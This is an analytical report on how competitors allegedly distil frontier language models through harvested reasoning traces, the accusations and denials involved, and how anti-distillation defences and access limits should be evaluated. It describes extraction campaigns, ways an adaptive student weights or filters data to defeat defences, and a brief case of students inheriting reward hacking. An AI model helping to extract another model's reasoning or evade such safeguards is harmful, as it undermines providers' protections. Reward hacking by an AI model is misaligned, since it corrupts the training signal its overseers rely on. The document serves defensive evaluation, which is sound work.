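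Grading every answer in an RL run takes a lot of requests. R1's runs used 512 answers per step, so 150,000 grades would cover 293 steps, while a run as long as R1-Zero's would need 5.3 million. A developer could make fewer requests by collecting a sample of judgements, training a reward model on them and using that model to score the remaining answers. DeepSeek built R1's helpfulness reward model this way, with its own DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models as graders throughout RL. He thinks it would cost too much and wouldn't help greatly, because such grades are messy.

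Someone copying a stronger model mostly can't use on-policy distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert notes that the services offering such models don't provide the information a student would need to match the teacher's probabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a substitute that needs only text. The attacker trains a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's, then trains the student until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. The student learns from its own writing, as in on-policy distillation, but the feedback measures how closely that writing resembles the teacher's, so it may reward imitating the teacher's style as much as its reasoning.

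### Why a small early harvest could matter

An attacker could take the few thousand cold-start traces from the stronger model instead of training its own R1-Zero, which is the most expensive part of R1's pipeline. If it collected 5,000 traces of 6,000 tokens each, the total would be 30 million tokens, which would cost $750 at an assumed price of $25 per million.

After that, the attacker no longer needs the outside model. It can alternate SFT and RL like any other developer, using its own checkpoints as the later teachers. Javaheri and colleagues argue that copied traces only have to teach the student how to solve harder problems, because RL can then teach it to solve them consistently.

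Their own results support this, though only for mathematics and small models. They acknowledge that real campaigns probably involve models orders of magnitude larger, and that nobody outside those campaigns knows which training stages they use.

If the provider later ends the attacker's access, the attacker keeps the text and every model it has trained on that text. It can also reuse the text. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the chance to reuse the result of one expensive query attracts developers short of computing power. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

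*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a commentator's blog post on Interconnected, predicts that permanently closing this route would only temporarily set back the laboratories that rely on it. The author expects independent laboratories to suffer most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

Borrowed traces save an attacker little money compared with the cost of pre-training. R1-Zero cost about $202,000, under 4% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, so a company that can afford to pre-train such a model can also afford an R1-Zero. The traces probably save more in time and failed experiments, and they may contain solutions that the attacker's own RL wouldn't find.

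An attacker today can also get traces lawfully by downloading open-weight reasoning models and sampling from them without limit. These may even be better teachers. Lambert reports that OpenThoughts and Olmo, the leading fully open projects for this kind of SFT data, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models. The best teacher is often an unexpected smaller model. So the case for copying a closed model is strongest in areas where open models are weak. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which the American labs are far ahead. A developer could build its first SFT dataset there from a set of problems and a closed model's answers, but he stresses that it would still need to do a lot of filtering, further data generation and RL.

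### What the attacker has to supply

RL needs problems with answers that the attacker can check. Lambert thinks finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building an SFT dataset, especially prompts that come with an environment, meaning the tools and automatic checks that RL on the same tasks would need. Access to the stronger model can help with this too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help develop RL environments, and that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI gave Claude conversations between their own models and users, then trained on Claude's responses. Real conversations are a ready source of realistic prompts, but most have no answer that a program can check. A model can also write the problems, but if it supplies a wrong answer key, RL will penalise correct solutions.

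The attacker also needs computing power for RL. Most of the computation in RL goes into generating answers, and Lambert points out in Interconnects that the model in training has to generate them itself, because it learns from its own attempts. Text from the stronger model can therefore replace some of the work before RL, but very little of RL itself.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that distillation could let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. If distillation made each unit of computing three times as effective, a developer with a tenth as much computing power would still be behind by a factor of more than three.

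Epoch calls its evidence patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the saving in pre-training was severalfold as measured by GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude as measured by MATH. A developer who cares about only a few skills can therefore save far more than one who wants a general model. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on the effect of distillation, which was only part of Olmo 3's training.

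Finally, the base model has to be capable enough to learn from the traces. Epoch lists the scores of the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, all with the same SFT dataset and no RL:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
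| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student scores about 10 points lower than the largest on MATH-500 and 44 points lower on AIME. Small models can learn to solve the easier problems from the teacher's traces, but they gain much less of its ability on hard problems. To come close to a leading model, an attacker therefore needs a large base model and the means to run RL on it, which only a well-equipped laboratory has.

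### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. It competes with the companies it accuses and supports American export controls on advanced chips. In the February 2026 post containing its first accusations, it also argued that distillation reinforces the case for those controls.

In that post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and in some cases information from other companies, but it didn't publish this evidence. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and in September it raised the figure again.

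| Company | Period | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before late February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | before late February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | before late February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. The figures average about 0.6 million exchanges a day for the earlier period and 1.6 million for the later one. Either the traffic grew or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

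The DeepSeek case has the clearest connection to RL. Anthropic says some requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), using it as a reward model. Lambert finds it extremely unlikely that these grades went into a live RL run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. He thinks a small team was experimenting, and that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

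The small number isn't conclusive, since R1's own cold start used only thousands of traces. But by 2026 DeepSeek had its own strong reasoning models and no longer needed an outside teacher to get started. Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind completed answers. Such traces may have the same weakness as Nguyen and colleagues' SFT data, which also came from a model that already had the answers.

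The other campaigns were large enough to matter for SFT. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. By comparison, Olmo 3's SFT dataset had 20 billion tokens, and R1's second SFT dataset had about 4.3 billion. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he warns that working out how to use it is a research problem, since training on a teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse.

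Anthropic alleges that Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, converted it into SFT data and used it to train Qwen models. These steps match the start of an R1-style pipeline. The 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the number of examples in R1's second SFT dataset, though we don't know how many Alibaba kept.

If a small early harvest of traces were enough, the companies would have little reason to keep collecting on this scale. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. One explanation for the continued collection is that each new model can solve problems that its predecessors couldn't, so a developer trying to keep up with the leaders wants fresh traces every few months. Another is that much of the traffic has little to do with traces. Lambert says that most distillation consists of using a model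 to process and refine existing data, and Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for its own research. An early harvest may be enough to get started in a new domain but not to stay close to the leading models.

OpenAI's allegation comes closest to describing the whole pipeline. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter that OpenAI sent on 12 February 2026 to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI says in the letter that Chinese developers have moved beyond extracting reasoning traces to multi-stage pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and "reinforcement-style preference optimisation". The last phrase could mean RL with a reward model or simpler methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers without drawing new samples. OpenAI names no model trained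 this way in the quoted passage.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese rivals. Either company can see the requests and replies its service handles, including requests to grade an answer, but not the training a customer does afterwards, so anything it says about later RL stages must be inferred or come from other sources.

### The US agencies' advisory

The US government made its own accusations on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. In it, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say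 the Chinese government is probably aware of it.

The case against DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models came out later:

| Model on the list | Released |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
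| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI model. At least eight of the twelve models therefore can't have contributed to the original R1 or V3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the agencies' own period ended.

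The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing V3 models until V3.2 near the end of that year. This would explain some entries, but GPT-5 came out after even the updated R1. The list may be accurate about the later V3 models, but it is poor evidence about how R1 first learned to reason.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but neither is a reasoning model that writes long traces. The obvious candidate would be o1, and Lambert recalls that around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. But o1 isn't on the agencies' list for DeepSeek, and the skills on the list don't fit R1 particularly well either. They include legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, but not mathematics, which made up more than half of the tokens in R1's second SFT dataset.

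The agencies also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher, given the models' release dates. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.

The agencies may still be right about distillation in general. They may have evidence they can't publish, and their claims about several other companies agree with Anthropic's. But this agreement may not be independent, since the agencies could have relied on information from the American developers.

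### What China and DeepSeek reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, calling them baseless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused the United States of suppressing competition and threatened countermeasures. Its statement doesn't discuss particular models or volumes. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to WSVN's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

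Both governments had reasons to take a firm public position. Shepard (2026) notes in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the advisory appeared a few weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. None of the six companies immediately answered Shepard's requests for comment.

The ministry also accuses the United States of double standards, with some justification. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so this differs from using a closed service against its terms. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* includes a closer parallel. In it, OpenAI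 says Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Computer Weekly adds that the accusers have also faced claims over training data, including Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. These cases weaken the moral complaint, but they don't show whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic and the agencies describe.

DeepSeek gave its account of R1 well before the 2026 accusations. It denied intentionally using OpenAI's synthetic data, but only for the final phase of pre-training. For the later stages, it said the reasoning traces came from R1-Zero, its own later models and human annotators. Outsiders can't check this without the unpublished dataset.

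### How much of the progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and NDTV's report gives no measurements to support either view.

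Lambert is also sceptical. He doesn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training, and he expects its share of the final performance to keep shrinking as developers spend more on RL. He isn't neutral either, since he works on open models and has used other developers' models to generate training data. But his argument about RL doesn't depend on trusting him, because R1-Zero's RL run didn't need a stronger teacher's traces, even if the base model had learned something from OpenAI's answers on the web.

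SFT's shrinking share of the gain can also be misleading. If SFT adds 5 points and the RL after it adds 30, SFT seems to account for a seventh of the gain. But RL might have added only 10 points without SFT, so the total gain would have been 25 points smaller. To measure what the stronger model's traces contribute, a developer would have to run the same RL stage with and without them. Javaheri and colleagues did this on small models. No company accused of copying has published such a comparison, and the stronger model's provider can't run it from the outside.

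It is also unclear whether copying limits a developer to second place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China can never get ahead because it distils American models, WSVN reports. That might hold for a student that only imitates, but rewards from RL don't depend on a teacher. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He attributes this largely to good internal distillation from Opus checkpoints. He thinks it unlikely that a Chinese model will overtake the American leaders in this way, but says a lot depends on when each company releases its models.

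## How should a defence against copying be tested?

An anti-distillation defence changes a model's outputs so that a student learns less from them while customers can still use them. Researchers usually test such a defence by training two students from the same base model. One learns by SFT from the teacher's ordinary answers, the other learns from the defended answers, and the researchers compare their single-attempt scores. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write the goal as two conditions:

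$$\text{Acc}(S) - \text{Acc}(S') > \delta \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}(T) - \text{Acc}(T') \leq \varepsilon$$

$S$ is the student trained on ordinary answers, and $S'$ is the student trained on defended answers. $T$ is the teacher, and $T'$ is the teacher with the defence switched on. A good defence has a large $\delta$ and a small $\varepsilon$, so it lowers the student's accuracy a lot and the teacher's very little.

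### Why a score after SFT can mislead

The two conditions don't cover what the attacker does with the student afterwards. In the earlier example, a defence that left the attacker with student B instead of student A would cut the single-attempt score from 40% to 9% and easily pass the test. But after RL, B could reach 90% while A stayed at 40%.

Javaheri and colleagues say they know of no earlier study that ran RL after a defence. The evaluations they list include one from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

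*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* proposes measuring the distilled student's reasoning boundary, because it indicates how well the student could do after RL. Kang and colleagues' results on pass@k make this a reasonable inference, but it is still a prediction.

Measuring the boundary also takes a fair amount of compute. Sampling 256 answers to each of 500 problems produces 128,000 answers, as many as 250 steps of RL at R1's rate of 512 per step. RL also has to update the weights, but a team with enough compute for the measurement probably has enough for a short RL run on a small model.

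The usual test can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, students picked up reward hacking from traces, but it showed only after RL. A defence that planted such a fault would look useless after SFT but might still ruin the attacker's RL run. It would also plant the fault in honest customers' answers, which is a good reason not to build it.

### Antidistillation sampling before and after RL

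Savani, Trockman and colleagues, in *Antidistillation Sampling*, interfere with the teacher's choice of tokens while it writes. The defender keeps a proxy student, a model that stands in for the attacker's unknown one, and estimates how much each possible next token would harm the proxy if it trained on that token. The teacher then samples from

$$\tilde{p}(v) \propto p_T(v)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

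where $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for token $v$, $\Delta(v)$ is the estimated harm and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives a sound step 70% and a misleading one 30%, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the sound step and 1 for the misleading one. The misleading step's weight becomes $0.3 \times e^{1} = 0.82$, and after rescaling the sound step has 46% and the misleading one 54%. The student gets a worse trace, but so does a paying customer.

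Javaheri and colleagues used this defence in their main test. The student was Qwen2.5-0.5B and the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with RL. They tried the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. A teacher that solves 60% of its problems would fall to 54%, 42% or 8%. The team thinks even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

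After SFT, the students trained on defended traces scored lower than the student trained on ordinary ones. RL then nearly closed the gap at the two lower defence strengths, and those students scored higher than a model trained by RL alone. The damage persisted at the highest strength, but the team attributes this to the teacher having become very bad.

This is the most direct evidence that a defence can pass the usual test and then fail, but it comes from a student that had little to gain from copying. In the team's main comparison, with the same student and teacher, undefended traces were worth only 1.3 points on average after RL:

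| Test set | RL alone | Distillation, then RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.5 | 49.1 | 0.6 |
| Minerva Math | 36.9 | 40.2 | 3.3 |
| MATH-500 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 0.0 |

RL would have closed most of the gap between these students even if the defended traces had taught nothing, because a model trained with RL and no teacher ends up within 1.3 points. The evidence against the defence is the small margin by which students trained on defended traces beat RL alone. On MATH-500, even undefended traces gave no advantage over RL alone. Llama-3.2-3B would have been a better student for this test, because it still scored 6.2 points higher after RL with the teacher's traces than without them.

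### Rewriting the finished trace

Antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's accuracy because it alters the reasoning trace while the teacher is still working out the answer. Other defences edit the trace after the teacher has finished.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, PART, that relies on two differences between how people read a trace and how a model learns from one.

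PART first removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". A person loses little without these words, but they have a large effect on SFT because the student doesn't expect them. The size of the training signal at one token, measured as the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, is

$$\|\nabla_z L\|^2 = \sum_v p_v^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

Here $p_v$ is the student's probability for token $v$, and $p_y$ is its probability for the token in the trace. If there are only two possible tokens and the student gives the trace's token 90%, the value is $0.81 + 0.01 + 1 - 1.8 = 0.02$. If it gives that token 10%, the value is $0.01 + 0.81 + 1 - 0.2 = 1.62$, which is 81 times as large. Ding and colleagues found that the student gave self-talk a lower probability than the average token throughout training.

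The other change is to put each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. Readers are used to this order, since mathematicians often state a lemma before proving it. A model that copies this order has to write each conclusion before working it out, and on hard problems it will often get the conclusion wrong.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model does the editing, which adds about 4% to the computation of a teacher like DeepSeek-R1. The editing doesn't change the final answer. In one comparison, 91% of the original text had a close match in the edited trace, against 18% for a summary of each segment. Ding and colleagues had 31 people compare traces, and most found the edited version about as informative as the original.

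A 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 54.17% on AIME 2024 after training on original traces and 46.88% after training on edited ones, a difference of about two problems out of 30. Reported scores also fell in coding and science, and with smaller students, so the effect is probably real. But training ended with supervised fine-tuning in every case, so these results don't show whether the gap would remain after reinforcement learning.

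The loss might not persist after RL. RL alone led R1-Zero to write "wait" and "verify" far more often, so a student that missed these habits during SFT could learn them later. RL would also penalise stating a conclusion too early whenever the conclusion is wrong. This remains a guess until someone runs RL on the two students.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues have another language model rewrite the trace so that a student learns less from it, while keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. They tried a simple instruction that states this aim and an automatic search for better instructions. The search proposes new instructions, trains proxy students on the resulting traces and scores each instruction by how much accuracy those students lose. They also developed versions that use gradients from a proxy student, but these may work poorly against a student that differs from the proxy.

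The best instructions reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. By the usual test, this is far better than antidistillation sampling, which also makes the teacher worse. Here too, the students received only SFT.

Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones. The team suggests that capable models learn the corrupted reasoning more effectively. But a strong base model also has more accuracy to lose, and SFT may suppress an ability without removing it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, RL recovered most, but not all, of what Qwen3.5-9B had lost through ordinary SFT. A large drop after SFT is therefore weak evidence of lasting damage, especially in a model that could already solve the problems.

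*Protecting the Trace* describes TraceGuard, which also works on finished traces. It identifies the sentences that matter most to the teacher's reasoning and corrupts them, without needing a proxy student or retraining the teacher. The paper derives the method from a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The game fits well because a provider has to release its answers before an attacker decides how to train on them. But corrupting the important sentences could also mislead a customer who reads the trace to check the answer, even if the answer is right.

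Rewriting can also help detect copying. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had the rewriting model insert a watermark, an association between a chosen trigger and a chosen response. If a suspect model gives that response to the trigger, it was probably trained on the marked traces. They report reliable detection from a few queries, with essentially no false alarms. A watermark could give a provider the evidence it lacks about what a customer did with the answers, though it doesn't prevent copying. The harder test would be to look for the watermark after RL, and again after the attacker has restarted from a base model. The restarted model would learn from the first student's filtered answers, which might never contain the trigger.

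### Students that adapt

The tests so far also use a student that trains on every trace it receives and gives each one equal weight, but real developers filter their data, as in every pipeline described earlier.

Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the contest as a game with two players:

$$\min_{q}\ \max_{w}\ V(q, w)$$

The teacher chooses a way of answering, $q$, that keeps it useful enough to customers. The student then chooses a weight $w$ for each example, and $V$ is the student's resulting ability. A passive test fixes the weights in advance, so it can only underestimate what the best student would achieve. The researchers derive a practical rule for the student that gives more weight to the examples with the most training value.

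With this rule, students recovered substantially more ability on GSM8K and MATH than in passive tests, even against the strongest existing defences. The researchers also built their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which needs little compute and combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student as the teacher writes. Defences that need more compute looked clearly better in passive tests, but they lost much of their lead once the student adapted.

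In its standard form, a product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them. If the teacher gives two possible steps 60% and 40%, and the proxy student gives them 20% and 80%, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, or 27% and 73% after rescaling. This moves the text towards what the student would have written anyway, so it presumably teaches the student little. The method needs no gradients, and Allouah and colleagues report that it also preserves the quality of the traces better than the defences that need more computation.

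They conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop. But their students didn't go through RL, and the students in Javaheri and colleagues' test of antidistillation sampling trained on the defended traces in the ordinary way. A capable attacker would combine distillation with RL, so these tests probably still overstate how well the defence works.

### Limits on access

Providers of closed models also hide the full reasoning traces, but this does not fully prevent copying. Removing more from the answers would hurt customers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for the steps of a proof. An attacker who wants training data sends the same request, so a model that withholds steps from the attacker also withholds them from the researcher. They consider it more sensible to restrict a single risky field. For instance, Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity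 requests, and this reportedly defeated one attempt to copy its cybersecurity skills.

A provider can instead try to limit how much anyone collects. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new measures had reduced the reasoning data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of measure:

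- controls on how reasoning data can move between accounts
- a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning
- account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests

Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. Giving up the revenue from that traffic makes the effort look serious, whatever its exact effect.

The result is recent and comes from Anthropic alone. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that it is based on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will hold. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that the 90 to 99% reduction is measured in reasoning tokens taken from Anthropic's own platform, so it wouldn't account for attackers who moved to another provider.

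It also measures volume, and a student's ability doesn't fall in proportion to the volume of its training data. Cutting the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for Moonshot and MiniMax by 99% would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, which is less than R1's second SFT dataset but far more than its cold start. The comparison is rough because Lambert counted whole exchanges and Anthropic counts only reasoning. Still, even a cut that large could leave enough for an attacker who plans to rely on RL afterwards. It would do more to hinder an attacker who needs fresh traces for every new model or wants to cover many fields.

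OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a different measure, from an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's protected reasoning and adapted their attempts to the defence. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. This is better than a passive test, but it also stops before any student has trained on the recovered reasoning.

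In a separate study of cyber skills, OpenAI did train students, all starting from the same pre-trained model. The baseline student learned from what customers normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's tool use. OpenAI then measured how much more a student learned if it also had the exact traces. This isolates the benefit of hiding the traces. To measure how much a student learns from the visible material alone, the study would also need a student that never learned from the teacher.

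In a September 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, as well as blocking them, to make copying less useful. The agencies also say that the accused companies have sophisticated ways of checking the quality of what they collect and detecting such countermeasures. If so, altered responses would have to get past those checks, and a test with a passive student would show little about whether they could.

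How much a defence harms honest users depends on how often the provider wrongly suspects them. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for its classifier. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.1%, one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and the classifier catches 99% of the attempts. Out of a million requests, it would stop 990 attempts and 999 honest requests, so about half of the stopped requests would be honest.

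Customers can tell when a request is blocked and can complain, though Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. If an answer is quietly altered instead, they may rely on it. Anthropic apologised for similar secrecy in June 2026, after using invisible safeguards on Claude Fable 5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that such safeguards can be narrower and quicker to release, but called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" because users should be able to see what protections are in place.

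### A test protocol

A better test would follow the attacker's pipeline to the end and compare the result with what the attacker could have achieved without the teacher. It could run as follows:

1. Set the attacker's budget in advance: the number of requests, the GPU-hours and the set of problems with checkable answers.
2. Train a baseline by RL alone, and give it the GPU-hours that the other students spend on SFT. Train another on traces from the best open-weight model, since an attacker could use those lawfully.
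3. Train a student on the teacher's undefended answers, and then apply RL.
4. Train students on the defended answers, with at least one team that knows how the defence works and may filter and weight the data as it likes.
5. Measure pass@1 and pass@k for every student after SFT, then run the same RL on each of them and measure again.
6. Run a second round. Use each RL-trained student's filtered answers to fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, and apply RL again.
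7. Measure what the defence costs honest users, including the readability of the traces and the number of wrongly flagged requests.

The result that matters most is how much of the teacher's benefit remains. If $s_0$ is the final score of the best baseline, $s_{\text{open}}$ that of the student trained on undefended answers and $s_{\text{def}}$ that of the best student trained on defended ones, the share that the attacker keeps is

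$$\frac{s_{\text{def}} - s_0}{s_{\text{open}} - s_0}$$

For Llama-3.2-3B, Javaheri and colleagues measured 24.3% with RL alone and 30.5% with undefended distillation followed by RL. If a defence lowered the second score to 27.4%, the attacker would still get half the benefit of distillation. If it lowered the score to 24.3% or below, the attacker would have done at least as well with RL alone.

The share is unreliable if the denominator is small. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, half of the benefit is about 0.65 points, while a score near 40% on a 500-problem test has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The test should therefore use problems that the teacher solves and the baselines mostly don't. Several RL runs per student would also help, because two runs with the same settings can end at different scores.

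The k in pass@k should again be close to the number of answers that RL will sample per problem. If the defence lowers pass@1 but not pass@k, RL will probably undo most of its effect. A defence that also lowers pass@k is more likely to last, but the evaluators still need to confirm this with the RL run.

The second round matters because restarting from the base model also discards any damage the defended traces did to the first student's weights. Bad stylistic habits would probably disappear, since the filter removes wrong or unreadable answers. Flawed reasoning that still reaches the right answer would pass the filter, so a defence that induces such reasoning could last longer than one that only makes the student less accurate.

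Developers could test limits on access in the same way, by training one student on a full set of traces, another on a tenth of it and a third on a hundredth, then giving each the same amount of RL. If the student trained on a hundredth performed as well as the others, a 99% cut in harvested data would slow an attacker very little. If it performed about as well as a baseline trained without a teacher, the cut would remove most of the reason to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to run this experiment because they already have the traces and can train much larger students than the 3-billion-parameter models a university team could afford.
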